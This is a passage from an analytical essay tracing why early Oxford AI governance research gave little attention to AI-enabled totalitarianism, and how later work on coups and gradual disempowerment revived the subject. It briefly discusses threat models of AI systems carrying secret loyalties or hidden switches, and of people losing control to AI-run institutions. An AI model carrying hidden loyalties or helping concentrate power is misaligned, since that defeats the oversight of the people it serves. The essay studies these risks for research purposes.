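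The account also differs from robust totalitarianism, in which leaders gain the power that the public loses. Kulveit and colleagues expected politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is, so that important decisions could become detached "from citizens and even politicians". The result might be a totalitarian state that has no dictator and is run for its own preservation, leaving a resistance with no obvious person to overthrow.

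"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Most of the paper's evidence concerns relative disempowerment. It cites the argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks shares in AI companies will protect them, but many of those aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations. To conclude that a similar loss of power would lead to extinction, one has to believe that courts, police and property rights will all stop protecting people who still own a great deal.

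The main dispute is over what people would do with AI that faithfully serves them. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing control and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues replied that a company or country that held back would fall behind, so knowing about the danger isn't enough without an agreement that binds competitors. Their reply is strongest for competition between countries, because within one country a legislature can bind every company at once, provided it acts while voters still matter to it.

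The remedies for a coup and for gradual disempowerment can also conflict. Competition among several AI developers makes it harder for one chief executive to seize power, but it speeds up the replacement of people. A single public project would reduce that competition, but a plotter would then need to capture only one organisation. Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of large corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Such figures could at least show which danger was growing faster.

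### What later researchers took from Oxford

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that democracies are "highly vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding" when the public loses power to "elites and leaders". Dafoe's agenda had used the phrase "totalitarian backsliding" five years earlier, and it too described power shifting from publics to elites and leaders. Dafoe said only that this shift could happen, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as under way or expected.

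They gave no source for the sentence, and neither the agenda nor the Lawfare article is among their 147 references. Coincidence seems unlikely, but they could have picked up the wording from a talk, a course or someone else's summary. They also sorted the causes of AI risk into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones, which resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into misuse, structure and accidents, but they credited a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

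Other researchers drew on the Oxford group's work but gave little attention to the texts that dealt most directly with domination. Finnveden and colleagues cited *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and Caplan's essay on totalitarianism, but neither Dafoe's agenda nor the superintelligence policy paper. Kulveit and colleagues cited two older works by Bostrom and a 2015 article in which Dafoe argued that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose. Their argument can reasonably be traced to that article, and the idea of value erosion probably can too, but they did not cite the agenda, where Dafoe had applied the idea to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse linked to a "research agenda" in a footnote as evidence that AI governance had never been only about misalignment, but did not give its title or author in the text.

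The personal links are stronger than the references. In the agenda, Dafoe thanked Karnofsky, Shulman and Hadshar. Shulman later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and Hadshar later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. Kulveit and colleagues thanked Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both of whom Dafoe had also thanked. Hendrycks and colleagues thanked Finnveden. Ideas may well have spread through conversations and shared drafts, in which case counting citations would understate the early texts' influence. But Dafoe thanked dozens of people for help with a long document, and his thanks don't show that any of them worked on the part about totalitarianism.

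Because the later research started afresh, it repeated some earlier proposals. Kulveit and colleagues proposed AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and tools to help large groups bargain and act together. In 2018, Dafoe had already suggested AI advisors and conditional votes for much the same purpose, and worried that they would arrive later than the surveillance.

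## Why so little research followed before 2023

Dafoe and Garfinkel do not appear to have publicly explained why GovAI wrote so little about AI and dictatorship. Two other former members of the Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Rose Hadshar, have given relevant accounts in hindsight. Sandberg wrote the institute's final report. Hadshar was a project manager there and now studies concentrated power at Forethought, according to her Forethought staff page. Any other explanation has to be inferred from what the Oxford researchers wrote at the time and from what had changed when others took up the subject.

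GovAI's small size explains part of the gap. Only one of its 64 follow-up works was mainly about how AI could end democracy. If two of the 53 pages in Dafoe's agenda count as being about dictatorship, researchers who picked topics at random, in proportion to the space each received, would be expected to write two or three works on it, with a 30% chance of writing one or none. GovAI therefore kept fairly close to the agenda's balance. It is harder to explain why Dafoe gave so little space to a risk he listed first, and why nobody gave it more later.

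### Timelines and priorities

Dafoe cautioned that the agenda's questions on domestic politics are "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as general AI within ten years, but he gave no reason. Perhaps he thought elections and welfare states change too slowly to matter in that time.

The caveat could have discouraged only people who expected general AI soon, and few experts did. In the agenda, Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a roughly 10% chance of machines beating humans at every task within a decade, and 25% within two. He thought more careful methods gave similar estimates. On those figures, research on domestic politics would have kept about 90% of its expected value even if it were useless if such AI arrived within a decade.

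A researcher could still have focused on the short case because nobody else would have time to prepare for it. But domestic politics would have fallen to half the value of a topic useful in both cases only if the researcher valued success in the short case nine times as much as success in the long case.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe also said that people needed to start thinking urgently about the dangers that the AI of 2017 could already cause, including surveillance.

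The choice of which dangers to study explains the lack of research better than timelines do. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) wrote that the institute's AI governance work focused "mainly on risk purely from AI systems with no human maliciousness", and named the 2018 report on malicious uses as an exception. Would-be dictators are usually malicious, so on this account the subject lay outside the institute's main interest. Sandberg's summary of the governance work covers races, expert surveys, China, ethics, the Windfall Clause, historical cases and openness, but not totalitarianism. He warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete.

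In a 2020 essay meant to recruit effective altruists, Dafoe noted a similar preference among them. He wrote that those who care most about existential risk often favour the superintelligence perspective, probably because it offers new and concrete ways for humans to lose all power. He also cited the philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague at the institute, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at 1 in 10. Ord gave no separate estimate for dictatorship, but he put the combined chance for all foreseen human-made dangers without their own estimates at 1 in 50. By these figures, unaligned AI was at least five times as likely as dictatorship to cause such a catastrophe.

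People outside Oxford shared this preference. The AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces coups as a danger that could be comparable to misalignment, the usual concern of people who worry about AI catastrophe.

Fear of misalignment explains why dictatorship was not the first priority, but it doesn't explain why so many other subjects came ahead of it. Dafoe, who ran GovAI, wanted a broader field, and GovAI published plenty of work that had little to do with misalignment, such as its study of China's AI strategy and its survey of American opinion.

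### Building a field before answering its questions

Dafoe's 2020 essay also describes two models of why research is valuable. In what he called the product model, a study is valuable because it answers a specific question, as covid vaccine research does when it produces a vaccine. In the field-building model, most of the value lies in the people, because research brings in new expertise, trains newcomers and gives thoughtful people enough standing that others will listen to them when decisions are made. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product.

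Dafoe's reason was that nobody could solve these problems years in advance. He considered international control of AI one of the most important, but predicted that any early blueprint for it was "almost guaranteed to fail". He compared it with the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger early, but the 1945–46 attempt to agree on international control depended on espionage, American public opinion and the quirks of individual negotiators. Dafoe concluded that the world would need experts who could adapt their knowledge at short notice and had access to those in power.

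An example with invented numbers shows how this could leave a gap. A typical study is worth 100, with 20 coming from its findings and 80 from the people it brings into the field. A study of dictatorship has findings worth twice as much but attracts half as many people, so it is worth 40 plus 40, or 80. A director who thinks like Dafoe would reasonably choose the typical study.

Dafoe's advice to newcomers fits the model. When Wiblin asked him for the most important question in the field, he declined to pick one and suggested that people look at the whole range of problems and ask which suited their background and interests. His examples of self-contained projects were historical attempts to control technology, models of races, forecasting, institutional design and public opinion research. The agenda's preface contains a similar refusal to recommend a single focus.

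A field that grows in this way covers whatever its members already want to study. Ding wrote about China, Zhang about public opinion and Leung about the state's relations with companies. If nobody who joins wants to write about dictators, the subject goes unstudied, however important it is.

The field-building model explains less well why research on dictatorship in particular was missing. A field builder has no more reason to avoid that subject than any other, and it might have attracted political scientists. Dafoe also thought that most people should still concentrate on producing good research, because that was how they would gain skill and authority. He published the 80% estimate in 2020, so it is only indirect evidence of how he chose projects in 2018.

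### Missing expertise

Dafoe admitted that he lacked the right people for part of the agenda. He called ideal governance, which covers protecting institutions from totalitarian capture, "the least developed in this document", and thought it was also the least developed part of the field. Hardly anyone was applying political science to it. In the preface, he invited experts to write short reviews of neglected topics.

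By the time of his 2018 interview, Allan Dafoe had spoken to many political scientists, and almost all of them thought the project important. But some branches of the discipline prefer experiments and quantitative methods, and future events are hard to study experimentally. Economists were moving faster. Some, including Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones, were already considering how advanced AI could affect growth and employment. GovAI's later work also focuses more on wealth and income than on armed repression.

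Oxford made the gap harder to fill. Sandberg recalled that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". Dafoe was evidently one of the few exceptions.

However, Dafoe and Zwetsloot were both trained in political science, and when they wrote together they chose to write about accidents, deterrence and competition. The branch of political science may have mattered, since Dafoe specialized in war and opened his 2017 talk with it. He showed that most wars kill relatively few people, while the two world wars account for most of the deaths. He argued that anyone who wants to reduce the harm from war should study the largest wars, even though some of his colleagues considered them a thing of the past.

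The same argument would support studying total dictatorship, which is rare, ahead of ordinary dictatorship, which is common. Dafoe didn't take the argument that far in the talk. A specialist in authoritarian regimes might have, though this is speculation.

Research on the subject was possible despite a shortage of specialists. Garfinkel, for example, wrote his essay on the future of democracy by applying a theory that Acemoglu and Robinson had already published.

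### Races, rivals and a pandemic

By 2017, Dafoe had more requests and questions than a dozen people could handle. Some of the questions came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who were asking what voting rule should govern a superintelligence once someone had built one. In that year's talk, Dafoe listed arms races, the military balance, economic nationalism and the governance of AI as the main topics of his work.

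Interest in an AI arms race then grew quickly, partly because Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Dafoe told Wiblin that Putin had made the remark off the cuff while talking to students about their science projects, but news organisations repeated it around the world. Dafoe feared that such talk could start a race even if nobody had planned one, because each country reacts to what it thinks the others believe, so he had good reason to spend his limited time on that problem.

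In 2020 some of the institute's staff began working on covid. According to Sandberg, they set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. The pandemic can't have been the deciding factor at GovAI, which produced more follow-up works in 2020 than in 2019, and still more in 2021.

Demand from governments and companies also doesn't explain what Dafoe emphasised in his opening chapter for the Oxford handbook. The chapter is an overview, so he could have given any risk as much space as he liked. He gave a section of its own to security competition between great powers, which he described as among the hardest dynamics to govern. This suggests that he worried more about rivalry between states than about tyranny inside them.

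### A risk without an owner

Dictatorship fell between misuse and structure, so perhaps no group of researchers considered it theirs.

AI governance as a whole had a similar problem. A commenter on Dafoe's 2020 essay thought the category was so broad that it seemed to mean everything non-technical about AI risk, and couldn't see why a secret state project to build superintelligence and a policy to protect equality belonged in the same field. Another reader replied that specialised branches would form with time, but none formed for dictatorship in the next two years.

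The dates count against this explanation. Dafoe named robust totalitarianism and put it first on his list in August 2018, six months before he and Zwetsloot published their division of AI risks. Little research followed even though the term was available earlier, which suggests that a clear label was not enough to attract researchers.

Confusion over categories hasn't prevented later work either. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that researchers are still "fairly conceptually confused about the space", and gave the lack of previous work as a reason. On her account, the confusion was at least as much a result of the neglect as a cause of it.

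### Ambivalence and the cost of accusation

Bostrom and Dafoe both thought the world might need concentrated power to prevent a catastrophe. That view arguably makes studying tyranny more urgent, but it also makes recommendations harder, because a measure that restrains one potential tyrant may help another.

Hadshar gave the example of auditors who could check AI systems for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But a well-meaning company might have hidden such a loyalty so that it could switch its systems off if a president used them to seize power, and the auditors would remove that protection too. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company's coup less likely but gives officials more power to abuse. She found that people disagree sharply about whether they would rather have Google or the American government as dictator of the world.

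Writing about coups is also politically risky. Hadshar's first draft of her article for 80,000 Hours was about AI-enabled coups, but she then widened the subject to extreme power concentration. She did this partly because she had come to care about other routes to power, but also in significant part because talk of coups seemed more likely to start political fights and make a broad coalition impossible. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) opens instead with familiar facts about the present, such as the almost 6 billion people who live without free and fair elections.

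She also worries about giving people ideas, and would not publish a detailed guide to seizing power with AI. She thinks the head of an AI company would learn little about technical methods from someone like her, but a head of state in a country with little AI might learn something useful.

The Oxford researchers had similar reasons to be tactful. They gave evidence to parliaments and hoped to influence AI companies, and the institute had joined the Partnership on AI, an organisation set up by the private sector. They could have lost access by describing the people they hoped to influence as possible dictators. This is inference, and nobody from GovAI seems to have said they held back for these reasons.

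Oxford researchers published other work that risked causing controversy or giving readers harmful ideas, so these concerns probably don't explain why so little research followed. Bostrom proposed surveillance necklaces in a journal article and accepted the controversy. GovAI's researchers helped write a long report on how people might misuse AI, which could have given some readers ideas.

### Oxford's restrictions

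According to Sandberg's report, it took 308 emails before the institute could spend one small grant that the university and the donor had already approved. A large part of the £13.3 million grant of 2018, the largest in the philosophy faculty's history, remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring altogether.

The institute also offered contracts of only two or three years and extended about 30% of them, which let it take chances on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't fit. Dafoe thought newcomers could need several months to catch up on AI governance. Someone who also had to learn how dictatorships survive would have had little time left to write about it.

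Sandberg wrote that GovAI left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI itself had put more weight on Dafoe's move to DeepMind. Either way, the group lost its full-time director in the same year it published its only direct work on the subject.

These limits explain why GovAI wrote few papers in total, but not why so few of them were about dictatorship. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, the governance group became its largest team, and GovAI published more each year. With twice as many people and the same priorities, GovAI might have produced two works directly about dictatorship instead of one.

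### What the revival reveals

The later growth of research offers a rough test, because each explanation implies that a particular change should have ended the neglect.

Dafoe's caveat about timelines poorly explains the lack of research. If domestic politics matters less when general AI is close, interest should have fallen as people came to expect it sooner, but interest rose. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that AI might surpass the best humans at skills useful for gaining political power "maybe in the next few years", and gave this as a reason to worry.

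The two positions are compatible if they concern different dangers. Dafoe's section covered gradual changes in the balance between citizens and rulers, while Davidson worried that somebody with superhuman AI could seize a country. For some researchers, shorter timelines made the first subject less pressing and the second much more pressing. Hadshar draws a similar distinction. A company would need a very large and sudden lead in AI to secretly build a robot army, but a president could make the army's systems personally loyal without such a lead, and could buy them from several competing suppliers.

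The explanation that researchers prioritized superintelligence passes the test better. If it is right, they should have turned to dictatorship once it looked like part of the problem they already cared about, and this is roughly what happened at Forethought. Hadshar's staff page lists *AI-Enabled Coups* beside three other reports she co-wrote in spring 2025, on types of intelligence explosion, the physical limits of AI progress and explosive industrial growth. She also said that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its present level. Dafoe, by contrast, had thought that even the AI of 2017 could be enough for universal surveillance and robotic repression. The subject therefore returned in a form closer to Bostrom's concerns than to the agenda's section on government.

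Stronger models probably helped persuade people that such AI was coming, but they can't be the whole explanation. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is dated October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A lack of expertise in political science was probably not the main obstacle, because researchers from other fields revived the work. Riedel is a physicist, and Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is a machine-learning researcher. Political scientists might still have written better studies.

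Research was held back less by a lack of money than by the inability to spend it. Oxford already had millions that it couldn't use, so a new grant to the institute would have changed little. Independent organisations such as Forethought let researchers work outside the faculty's rules. The field had also grown, in Sandberg's words, from a small team to "a vibrant network of think tanks", so more people could choose a less popular subject even as governments asked for more advice.

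The field-building model predicts a delay because people learn before they write. Dafoe had also noted that specific research products become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent. Hadshar's career fits this pattern, but she spent the three years before Forethought on contract work elsewhere, including for Open Philanthropy, so her later work can't be attributed to Oxford alone.

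Political events are the hardest change to assess, because so many happened in these years. Hadshar's example of elections without democratic government was Russia, which GovAI could also have used in 2018. The subject doesn't seem to have become less politically sensitive either, since Hadshar still felt that sensitivity and chose a duller title because of it.

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them.

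| Explanation | Main evidence | Change that should have ended the neglect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to superintelligence and misalignment | Testimony from Sandberg and Dafoe | Human takeover starts to look like part of the same problem | Strong |
| Matching people to topics in order to build a field | Dafoe's stated strategy | Trained people turn to specific problems as these become urgent | Moderate to strong |
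| Demand for work on races and rivalry | Dafoe's talks and later overview | The field grows faster than the demand | Moderate |
| Oxford's restrictions and small staff | Sandberg's testimony | Researchers find independent employers | Moderate for total output, weak for the choice of subject |
| Missing expertise | Dafoe's admission and Sandberg on hiring | Political scientists join | Weak to moderate |
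| Ambivalence and political cost | Hadshar on her own later choices | The subject becomes less sensitive | Weak for Oxford |
| No clear category | Inference from the classifications | Researchers agree on a category | Weak |
| Short timelines | One caveat in the agenda | Timelines lengthen | Very weak |

The first two reasons probably worked together. Many people drawn to the field cared most about misaligned superintelligence, and Dafoe encouraged newcomers to follow their interests. The field could therefore produce almost no work on totalitarianism even if he valued it and nobody decided to leave it out.

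The neglect has only partly ended. Hadshar called extreme power concentration "way more neglected" than extinction from AI. She thought working on it would be a competitive use of an extra researcher's time even if it were only a hundredth as important. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.
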